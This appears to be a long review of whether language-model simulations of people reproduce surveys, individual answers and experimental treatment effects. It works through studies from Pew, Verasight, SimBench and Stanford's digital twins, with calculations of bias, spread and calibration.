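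One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts are uncertain. The field has also grown quickly since the search in March 2025. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for 2026 alone. But the habits seem to have persisted. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) says that much of the literature offers a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism and rarely measures how much the runs differ.

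Reproducing a well-known social pattern is weaker evidence of validity for language-model agents than for rule-based ones because of training-data leakage. If simulated users split into groups that only talk among themselves, the language model may be reproducing what researchers have written about echo chambers.

Most of the 35 studies relied on a single run, and cost is one likely reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simple simulation with 100 agents cost $5 per run with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, each run would cost $100 and the whole test $100,000. (They give half a million dollars, which doesn't follow from their own figures.)

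Repeating the runs isn't enough to validate a model if they all depend on a detail that seemed unimportant. Ye and colleagues had two GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. When this description was a bulleted list, the agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often than when it was plain prose with the same meaning. Thirty runs of each version showed that the difference was not due to chance, but could not show which version was closer to human behaviour.

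Putting the description in a table had just as drastic an effect in games against an opponent that always cooperated. In these games, cooperating earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5, so the largest possible gap is 2 points. The agents earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose, so they must have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with prose.

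The effect of the description's format also depended on the language model. The largest gap in cooperation was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A developer who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter. Other changes, such as how the prompt presented the earlier rounds, made little difference even to GPT-5.2. Some results are therefore robust, but it is hard to know which without testing.

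### How individual errors grow or cancel

Many researchers test simulated people one at a time, for example on survey questions. Individual accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate group, and a group can be accurate without it because independent errors largely cancel in the average.

Interaction between agents can enlarge or shrink an error they all share. Suppose the share of people who go to a new restaurant settles at s = a + r·s, where a is the share who would go anyway and r measures how strongly people respond to others. An error of e in a then causes an error of e/(1 − r) in s. A 5-point error grows to 25 points if people follow the crowd and r is 0.8, but shrinks to 2.8 points if they avoid crowds and r is −0.8. Testing each agent alone gives no information about r, so it can't show whether interaction will enlarge or shrink the error.

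A simulation also needs good probabilities for each action, because it draws the agents' actions from them. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two sizes of the Ministral language model predicted whether users of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment. The larger model was right 54% of the time and the smaller one 49%, but the larger model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 20 points on average, compared with 17 for the smaller one. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore have given the simulation worse-calibrated probabilities. The larger model's Brier score, 0.294, was also worse than the score from always predicting 50%. Using each user's past share of likes as the probability worked better than either model, with 59% accuracy and an average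 gap of 6 points.

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) directly compared individual and group accuracy. The main data were 9,455 simulations in which a network of 32 language-model agents agreed or disagreed with a statement over eight rounds. Itkin fitted small statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion. In the individual test, these models always received the agents' actual earlier opinions. In the group test, they started from the first round and used their own predictions as input for each later round, so an early error could spread.

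Adding the neighbours' opinions improved the individual predictions in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test setting. It also improved the group forecasts for new questions on average, but the results were too uncertain to establish an improvement for new questions on new networks. Adding the agents' past opinions improved the individual predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations but did not clearly improve the group forecasts.

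In one combination, better individual predictions came with much worse group forecasts. The individual error here is the log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes:

| Information used by the statistical model | Individual error | Error in the share of agents who agree |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own current and first opinions | 0.224 | 9 points |
| Also the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 21 points |
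| Also the number of neighbours and their opinions | 0.145 | 27 points |

Itkin chose this example because the reversal was clear, and most combinations showed no such reversal. But in this example, a developer who picked the model with the best individual predictions would have gotten the worst group forecast of the three.

The mathematical limit on the group error is often too loose to help. It depends on the sum of the individual errors over all agents and rounds, here 256 predictions. If the statistical model predicts 57% every time the true chance is 50%, the limit on the forecast share's error is more than 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. The real error may be far smaller, but measuring it requires running the whole group.

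Itkin's statistical models imitated language-model agents, and the paper notes that reproducing a simulation does not show that it describes human societies accurately. This matters to any company that replaces expensive language-model agents with a cheaper statistical copy. If the copy's forecast is within 3 points of the original simulation's, and the original's is 15 points off from real customers' behavior, the copy's forecast is 12 to 18 points off.

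## Do simulated respondents answer as real people do?

Most tests of simulated people compare their answers with real survey answers, because pollsters have published results for many thousands of questions, which provide far more outcomes to test against than elections or product launches do. Language models often come close to the average answer on familiar questions, but they do worse on new topics and small groups. Their answers also usually vary too little, which distorts any probability estimated from repeated runs.

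### The first studies

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues described participants in US election surveys to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and had it predict how each would vote. The simulated votes closely matched the real ones. But votes are unusually easy to predict because most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, and the descriptions included each person's party.

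Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, had ChatGPT 3.5 adopt personas and rate each persona's feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but individual ratings varied less between personas than between people. The same prompt also gave different results over three months, so a company that validated its simulation at the start of that period could have been getting noticeably different results by the end.

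### Tests against recent polls

Pew Research Center, a US organisation that runs its own polls, tested whether simulated surveys could reproduce the results of high-quality real ones. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

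The survey company Verasight has run a series of similar tests. Morris's *Synthetic Sampling Report* (2025), the first in the series, found average errors between 4 and 23 percentage points, depending on the language model. About 3% of people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Errors were larger within groups than overall. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026) found errors within groups of 10 points on average and up to 30 points for the smallest groups.

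Verasight's fourth report, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, used questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers, which makes it harder to suspect Verasight of choosing questions that suited its argument. Verasight put the questions to 2,000 US adults in December 2025. The report concludes that the simulated answers failed to match the human ones on both political and non-political questions. The model never selected some answer options that real people had chosen.

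Simulated respondents are much more accurate on familiar questions than on newer ones. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the errors were about 2 points on familiar questions and up to 12.8 points on newer ones. A likely reason is training-data leakage, because pollsters publish new results every month for questions such as whether people approve of the president. A company asking about a product nobody has seen yet should expect errors closer to those on the newer questions.

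In the same test, adding more simulated respondents helped little. When Verasight increased their number from 500 to 5,000, the error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. The same increase in a random sample of real people would have cut the standard error of a 50% share from 2.2 points to 0.7.

*SimBench*, the collection of 20 datasets from the first section, covers a wider range of tasks, including moral dilemmas and economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. It measures the distance between two sets of answers as the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. The score is then:

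score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model from people / distance of an even split from people)

*SimBench* gives a model 100 if it matches people perfectly and 0 if it does no better than spreading its answers evenly over the options. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. If 73% of real customers would answer yes to a yes/no question, an even split is off by 23 points. A score of 40.8 then corresponds to an error of about 14 points, so the simulated share would be about 59% or 87%. This is approximate because *SimBench* divides by the even split's average error across a dataset. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher.

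Many of the testers have an interest in the result. Verasight sells surveys of real people. Pew depends on such surveys, and *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) says that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. On the other side, the trade publication CMOtech UK reports a study in which simulated respondents from the company Electric Twin gave results close to those of human samples. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but whoever picks the questions can strongly influence the verdict, because the same simulation can be off by 2 points on familiar questions and by 12.8 points on newer ones.

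### What "85% as accurate" means

The best-known favourable figure is 85%, the accuracy of the Stanford twins relative to people's own consistency. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe the study in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They revised the paper in November 2026 and reran the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The simulations received different amounts of information about each person, but never the answer they had to predict. Dividing each accuracy by the participants' own consistency gives the ratio in the last column:

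| Method of predicting each person's answers | Correct answers | Ratio to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

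Giving everyone the most common answer gives a ratio of 75% without any information about individuals, so the twins' progress is much smaller than ratios of 85% or 92% suggest. The interviews close half of the gap between that rule and people's own consistency, and the interviews and surveys together close two thirds. This is still real progress, and much more than demographic details achieve.

A simulation can also match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose someone's answer to a yes/no question depends on their mood, and they answer yes 90% of the time. Two of their answers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A simulation that always answers yes agrees with them 90% of the time, while one that answers yes in 90% of runs, as the person does, agrees with them only 82% of the time. This measure of accuracy therefore gives a higher score to a simulation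 that always gives the likeliest answer. A developer who tunes for that score could end up with 1,000 simulated customers like this one who all answer yes, and a tool that shows 100% where the right figure is 90%.

The ratio also covers only survey answers. The participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were off by 0.29 on average when predicting people's choices. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using each participant's own earlier choices gave 0.21. Two hours of conversation did not help predict what people did with money, which is closer to what the shop wants to know than their opinions are.

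Three of the researchers, including Park, later founded Simile. A fourth holds shares in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. They designed the study and collected the data before the companies existed, but revised the paper afterwards. The revised paper does report unflattering results, including those from the games.

### Twins on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on newly designed studies as well as established ones. They built the twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The same people then took part in 19 further studies, with 164 outcomes such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the simulated and the real answer, as a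 fraction of the scale:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The detailed answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the demographic details, though they helped a little to tell people apart. If the answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins put two people in the right order 56% of the time. The twins' average answers were also off by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten real people would be as accurate.

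Several of these researchers had built the twins and earlier reported a relative accuracy of 88% for them, so they had little reason to want a poor result. The 88% came mostly from well-known questions and experiments, and the comparison behind it left out the simpler baselines in the table.

The two groups disagree on whether twins reproduce anything specific to the individual. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated. Park and colleagues found the same for simulations built from demographic details, but the opposite for those built from interviews and surveys, which matched the person on 73% of questions and the generic model on 64%. Park and colleagues' newer model may explain some of the difference. But when Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, neither beat their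 best correlation with GPT-4.1, 0.23.

The questions probably matter more. The interviews in Park's study covered many of the same subjects as the General Social Survey. They contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey's questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about matters such as hiring algorithms and online targeting, on which a personality test gives few clues. A company that buys twins should therefore ask what information they contain about its own subject, not just how much they contain.

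### How a correct average hides a wrong distribution

Suppose that the shop asks customers how likely they are to buy a product, from 1 to 5, and gets these answers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Simulated customers | 0% | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0% | 3.3 |

The averages are identical, so comparing only the averages would reveal no error. But the shop wants to know how many people will buy, and the simulated share can be far too low or far too high, depending on which answers lead to a purchase. If only people who answer 5 buy, the true share is 30% and the simulation gives 0%. If everyone who answers 3 or more buys, the true share is 70% and the simulation gives 95%.

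Bunching of this kind is common. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the answers from simulations based on demographic details had 70% of the standard deviation of real people's answers, and the answers from simulations based on interviews and surveys had 87%.

A rough calculation shows what this does to a probability. Assume that customers' interest in an offer follows a bell curve, that they buy if their interest is above some threshold, and that the simulation gets both the average and the threshold right. If the simulated standard deviation is 70% of the real one, a simulated 73% corresponds to a true share of 67%, a simulated 95% to 88%, and a simulated 99% to 95%. The simulation underestimates refusals by the largest factor when the simulated share of buyers is highest. At 99%, it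 predicts one refusal in a hundred customers, when there would really be five.

Simulated answers to different questions can also be too strongly correlated. The average correlation between two survey answers, ignoring its sign, was 0.12 among Park's participants but 0.36 in the simulations based on demographic details. If half of all customers like each of two products, a correlation of 0.12 means that 28% like both, while 0.36 means 34%. The simulation would overestimate the market for a bundle even if it were right about each product.

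One cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A model that only continues text spreads its probability over many possible answers, and further training on answers that people prefer concentrates it on the best one. *SimBench* found that this training improved simulations on questions where people largely agree, because the models followed instructions better, but worsened them on questions that divide people, because the models' answers became less varied. Large models still gained overall. But a company is more likely to pay for a simulation when it doesn't know which way customers will go, and this training makes simulations of those questions worse.

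### Exaggerated and compressed group differences

An overall figure can also be right while the figures for groups within it are wrong. Suppose 60% of city customers and 40% of rural customers like a product, and the two groups are the same size. A simulation that gives 90% and 10% has the correct overall figure of 50%, and so does one that gives 50% for both. A shop that relied on the first simulation might not stock the product in rural branches, while one that relied on the second would miss the difference between city and rural customers.

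Simulations probably exaggerate because a short persona gives the model little else to go on. If the prompt mentions that someone is conservative, their conservatism influences every answer, whereas a real conservative also has a job, a family and some opinions that aren't conservative. Park and colleagues' results support this explanation. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 in simulations based on demographic details, and 0.38 in simulations whose prompts included interviews and surveys.

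Simulations can also understate the differences between groups when the model's usual answer outweighs the persona. Verasight found that its twins pulled the answers of party groups towards an even split, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Because the errors can go in either direction, a company can't correct them by shrinking or stretching all group differences by the same factor. It has to compare the simulated answers for each important group with real ones.

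Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park's study, richer information about each person reduced the accuracy gaps by education and income to under 3 points, no larger than the gaps in how consistently these groups answered when they took the survey twice. The error for poorly represented groups may therefore come partly from a lack of information in the prompt, which a company could fix by interviewing more people from those groups.

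### Turning sentences into ratings

Maier and colleagues used 57 Colgate-Palmolive surveys of personal care products. They reduced the bunching in the simulated answers by having the model write a sentence, which software then compared with five reference statements.

The software represents each sentence as a long list of numbers, such that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and calculates how similar the reply is to each statement. It then subtracts the lowest similarity from all five and scales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a simulated consumer writes "I might try it if it were on sale":

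| Rating | Similarity to the reference statement | After subtracting the lowest | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 21% |

One sentence therefore produces a whole distribution of ratings, which is reasonable because a hesitant reply is compatible with several of them. But this means a realistic spread doesn't show that the simulated consumers differ from each other as real ones do. If all 1,000 wrote this same sentence, the tool would still report that 57% chose 4 or 5.

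Gemini's results fit this concern, because removing the personal details improved its match with the human distribution but spoiled its ranking of the products. A company using the method should check how much the replies themselves vary and whether products that real customers prefer also get higher simulated ratings.

### Where the errors enter

In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate a simulated survey into three layers, using a scheme they call ReliMap. They tested eleven language models on questions about party preference, immigration and religion, and on reactions to a Chinese company's scandal on social media.

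The bottom layer is the model's answer when it knows nothing about the respondent. On SimBench's distance measure, these answers were 13 to 83 percentage points from the real distribution, depending on the model and the question. GPT-4.1 was 67 points off on party preference. Larger models were not consistently better at this layer.

As Wang and colleagues added more facts about each person to the persona, the models predicted individual answers better, but each addition helped less than the one before. The most informative fifth of the facts contained about half of the information about the answer. The most informative half contained 79% to 86% of it, compared with 44% to 47% for a random half. Identifying the informative facts requires real answers, but a company with some past customer data could use it to pick them out and shorten its personas.

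Better predictions of individuals did not always improve the overall distribution. In 26% of the steps that added facts, one got better while the other got worse. For example, when a Qwen model received more information about people surveyed about the effects of immigration, it predicted 9% more of their answers correctly, but the share it assigned to "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, further from the real share of 31%. "Quite good" was a sensible guess for many people, and the model chose it too often.

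The top layer combines the simulated people into a population. As Wang and colleagues added simulated people, the distance from the real distribution fell quickly, then levelled off at around 50 to 100 people. When they used samples of real answers instead, the distance kept falling towards zero, so most of the remaining error in the simulations came from the other two layers.

A company can use the layers to find the source of its errors. It can ask the model a question it already has real answers to, first without a persona, then with short and long ones, and then with more people. If the answers are far off without a persona and barely change with one, the company needs another model or better facts about its customers.

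### What larger models improve

Language models have improved quickly, so today's errors may not last. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, measured how much increasing model size improves simulations. They used 85 models with the same design (Qwen3) and the same collection of training text, but different sizes and amounts of training computation. The models predicted answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments, and the 2019 answers of participants in a long-running US study, given their answers since 1986.

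Predictions improved steadily with more computation on all three tasks. The amount of computation explained 85% of the differences between models on the values survey, 88% on the long-running study and 97% on the experiments. These models were small, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate how the gains would affect accuracy. They expect most simulations of opinions and behaviour to improve quickly, especially for populations that English-language websites cover well, but expect slower progress for other populations and for forecasts of how people's lives will change.

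Commercial tools may not improve as smoothly. The study used models that only continue text, and measured the probabilities they assigned to multiple-choice answers. Most companies use models trained further as assistants, and this training can narrow the range of answers. Park and colleagues found that when given only demographic details, the older GPT-4o narrowed the variation very little, while Claude Opus 5.5 narrowed it by 30%. Switching to a newer model can therefore improve some results and worsen others.

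More reasoning before each answer doesn't seem to help either. In *SimBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with extra reasoning and 40.8 without it, and Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models that reason at length. Careful reasoning may even be a poor way to imitate people who answered in a few seconds.

Ziems and colleagues also found that larger models were no better than smaller ones at reproducing some human habits. One is risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe option to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. Another is using what was learned in one task to guess the rewards in a related one. Even after fine-tuning, models with 8 billion parameters did no better than models with 0.5 billion. Both habits affect ordinary purchases, such as when a customer stays with a familiar brand rather than risk a new one, or tries a new product because they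 liked another from the same company.

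## Can simulated people predict the results of experiments?

A simulation that gives the wrong share of buyers may still be right about how much an offer changes that share. Researchers and companies measure such changes with randomised experiments. They choose at random who sees the offer (the treated group) and who doesn't (the control group). The treatment effect is the treated group's average result minus the control group's.

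In a simulated experiment, a language model plays the people in both groups. The treated group's prompts include the offer and the control group's prompts leave it out. Researchers subtract the control group's average from the treated group's, as they would in a real experiment, and compare the result with the effect measured in real people.

### Why some errors cancel

Suppose 73% of simulated customers buy with the offer and 65% buy without it, while the real shares are 58% and 50%. Both simulated shares are 15 points too high, but the simulated effect of the offer, 8 points, is correct.

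Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging many runs, but they make the simulated difference between two groups more accurate. If each group's simulated share has a typical error of σ, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). When σ is 15 points, this is 6.7 points for a correlation of 0.9 and 2.1 points for 0.99. If the correlation is below 0.5, the difference is less accurate than either share.

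Comparing simulated customers with and without an offer cancels only the errors that are the same in both groups. If simulated customers respond to offers twice as strongly as real ones, the predicted effect will be twice as large as the real one, even if the control group matches perfectly. An error in the control group can also leave too little room for an effect. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, simulated an experiment in which people discussed a problem in groups of five, and each member knew different facts about it. Among real people, an AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9. The groups simulated with Claude Sonnet 5.5 already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without a facilitator, so the facilitator could add at most 2.8, and it added 1.0.

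Simulations that predict people's answers accurately can therefore still be wrong about treatment effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared the two kinds of accuracy using an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small commercial models predicted individual answers with errors only 7% larger than those of simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors on treatment effects were 2.1 times as large as the regressions'. Across countries, the accuracy of the simulated answers was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the simulated effects (a correlation of 0.10).

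Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers, as a careful company might before a launch. This prompt, which gave the model examples from similar respondents, made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A company that has checked its simulation only against ordinary survey answers therefore knows little about how well the simulation predicts the effect of an offer.

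### How GPT-4 did on 70 survey experiments

The best-known evidence for simulated experiments is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which Ashokkumar and colleagues published in Nature in July 2026. They collected 70 experiments from surveys of nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, recording their plans before seeing the data. Ashokkumar and colleagues described hypothetical Americans to GPT-4, showed it the same messages and questions, and calculated the effects from its answers.

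The predicted effects were strongly correlated with the real ones, and about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), gives a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. In the Nature version, correlations also stayed high for studies that nobody had posted before the training data ended, so recall of published results can't explain the success.

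This check will be harder to repeat with newer models. Luke Hewitt, one of the researchers, told Miller (*Social Science Moves In Silico*, 2025) that newer models were trained on more of the published experiments and that some can search the web. Testing them may require an archive of studies that have never been online.

The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many treatments at once, usually on the same outcome. The correlations may have been lower because such treatments have similar effects, which makes them harder to tell apart. Suppose a model's predictions have random errors of 5 percentage points. If the real effects of the options have a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation between predicted and real effects is 0.85. If the standard deviation is 2 points,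 the same errors give a correlation of only 0.37. A company that compares five versions of one advertisement is probably closer to the second case.

### Shrinking effects that are too large

GPT-4 predicted the right pattern of effects. However, the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economics researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the study.

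Shao and colleagues reanalysed the 156 effects in the archive that the original researchers had expected to find. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the real effects, but the squared error of the raw predictions was only 10% lower than if GPT-4 had predicted no effect every time. When Shao and colleagues multiplied each study's predictions by a single factor estimated from the other studies, the squared error was 66% lower than with predictions of no effect.

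The two percentages are enough to work out the approximate factor. Let R be the typical (root-mean-square) size of the predictions divided by that of the real effects, and let c be their correlation, measured from zero instead of from their averages. The improvement over predicting zero is then:

raw predictions: 2cR − R²  and  predictions with the best common factor: c²

Setting these equal to 0.10 and 0.66 gives c = 0.81 and R = 1.56. The best factor is c/R, or about 0.52. It is smaller than 1/1.56, or 0.64, because the predictions also contain random errors. Some of the largest predictions are large partly by chance, so they need to shrink further.

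If the shop's simulation exaggerates as much as GPT-4 did, its simulated effect of 8 points becomes a forecast of about 4. Bickley adds that GPT-4's forecasts and human forecasts were more accurate combined than either was alone.

But the factor of 0.52 comes from GPT-4 and this kind of survey experiment. Shao and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate an experiment in which Americans read that 79% of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. Among 3,987 real participants, the message shifted beliefs about what other people think and do by 0.35 standard deviations. The simulated shift was 0.07, so halving it would have increased the error. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that success in one set of experiments does not statistically guarantee success in a new one. A company needs to estimate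 the factor from past experiments like its own, with the same model and prompts, and estimate it again when the model or prompts change.

Small effects also make matches misleading, because a forecast of no effect is then close to the truth too. Shao and colleagues counted how many of GPT-4's 156 raw predictions matched the real effect to within 0.2 standard deviations, after allowing for sampling error. GPT-4 matched 58, but predicting zero every time would have matched 72. The evidence that GPT-4 responded sensibly to the messages comes from the other 84 effects, where predicting zero fails. GPT-4 matched 16 of these, compared with 1.6 expected from an equally noisy simulation unaffected by the message. A seller who advertises that simulated effects "match" real ones should also report how often a forecast of zero would have matched.

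### Effects that appear only in the simulation

The results are less encouraging across a wider range of studies. Cui and colleagues simulated 156 randomly selected experiments from psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects (the effects of one factor on its own). But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was about 0.5, and the simulated effects were again too large.

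These two rates would make a significant result in a simulation almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, and 50 of them would have an effect on real customers. A simulation with these rates would find a significant effect for about 41 of the 50 that work and about 42 of the 50 that don't. A significant result would therefore change the chance that an idea works from 50% to 49%. The calculation is somewhat unfair to the models, because both rates are the highest among the models tested and may come from different models, and because some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

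One reason for so many significant results is that researchers can make any simulated effect significant, however small, by adding simulated participants.

How far a simulation exaggerates also depends on the model. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, and just under half of them also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline. The verdicts raised the ratings slightly, and all three models reproduced the direction of this effect. This table shows how much of the variation in ratings the verdicts accounted for, after setting aside the part due to political affiliation. The last column compares the changes across 63 combinations of headline, political group and verdict:

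| Who gave the ratings | Variation due to the verdicts | Correlation with the human changes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | 0.72 |

A developer who looked only at the correlations might consider Llama a little worse than the others and miss how strongly it overreacted. (The models ran at temperature 0, which may have reduced the other variation in their ratings and so raised their percentages.)

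A simulation can also get the average effect right but the distribution of answers wrong. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had several models repeat nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or what minimum price to set in an auction. The models largely reproduced the outcomes of the original hypothesis tests. For example, they set higher minimum prices when there were more bidders, as people do. But the models' answers often had the wrong spread, and missed the extreme values and separate clusters found in people's answers. A retailer could use such a simulation to test whether a new payment scheme raises the average order, but not to estimate how often orders will exceed its stock.

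When the outcome is yes or no, the wrong spread can also distort the estimated effect. Suppose an advertisement raises every customer's interest by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of them would have bought without it. The share of buyers then rises by 8 points. If simulated interest varies only 70% as much as real interest, the simulated share rises by 11 points. For a product that only 5% would have bought without the advertisement, the same simulation underestimates the rise, giving 1 point instead of 2.4.

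### When the outcome is an action

Most of these experiments measured what people said after reading something. Companies usually want to know what people will do, and the evidence that simulations can predict this is weaker.

In Li and Ji's climate experiment, the models' errors were largest for environmental actions. Participants' belief in climate change correlated only weakly with their actions (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from values and beliefs to behaviour. This suggests that the model partly inferred actions from attitudes. To test this further, Li and Ji rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern.

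In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) compared simulations with real clicks from 67 past A/B tests. In these randomised experiments, a company shows different customers different versions of a page or advertisement. For each test, they simulated 1,000 customers who had taken part and showed both versions to every simulated customer. Using the same customers in both groups removed chance differences between the groups and cut the standard error by more than half.

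The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of the tests. About a third of the real tests were inconclusive, so some of the recorded directions may be due to chance. But the simulated effects were far too large, with an average error several times the size of the median real effect. Hut and Masoero also classified each simulated and real result as probably positive, probably negative or unclear. The classifications agreed in 41% of the tests, compared with 33% expected by chance, but the standard error was 6 points, so the difference could be luck.

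To correct the size, Hut and Masoero first simulated the customers' clicks in the period before each test, when the real clicks were already known. They fitted a rule that turned the simulated clicks into realistic ones, then applied it to the simulated test. On 16 of the tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, so the typical error fell by a factor of about nine. However, most of the real effects were small, so almost any rule that shrinks the predictions towards zero would greatly reduce the error, and the improvement does not show that the corrected simulation distinguishes good advertisements from bad ones any better.

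Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, got much better results without simulating people. Vivalt gave language models the plans of economics experiments, most of them registered with the American Economic Association, and asked for the expected effect and a range. One question was how much a pricing scheme would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something. The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended.

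The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The three newest models exaggerated the real effects only slightly. The slope relating their forecasts to those effects was between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. For five of the six models, 75% to 83% of the results fell inside the ranges meant to contain 80%.

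Leakage is unlikely to explain these results. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks or abstracts, and the models still beat the average of the other papers when up to half of the papers were removed, starting with those the models had predicted best. But the sample favours experiments with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans matched a published result closely enough and passed the other checks.

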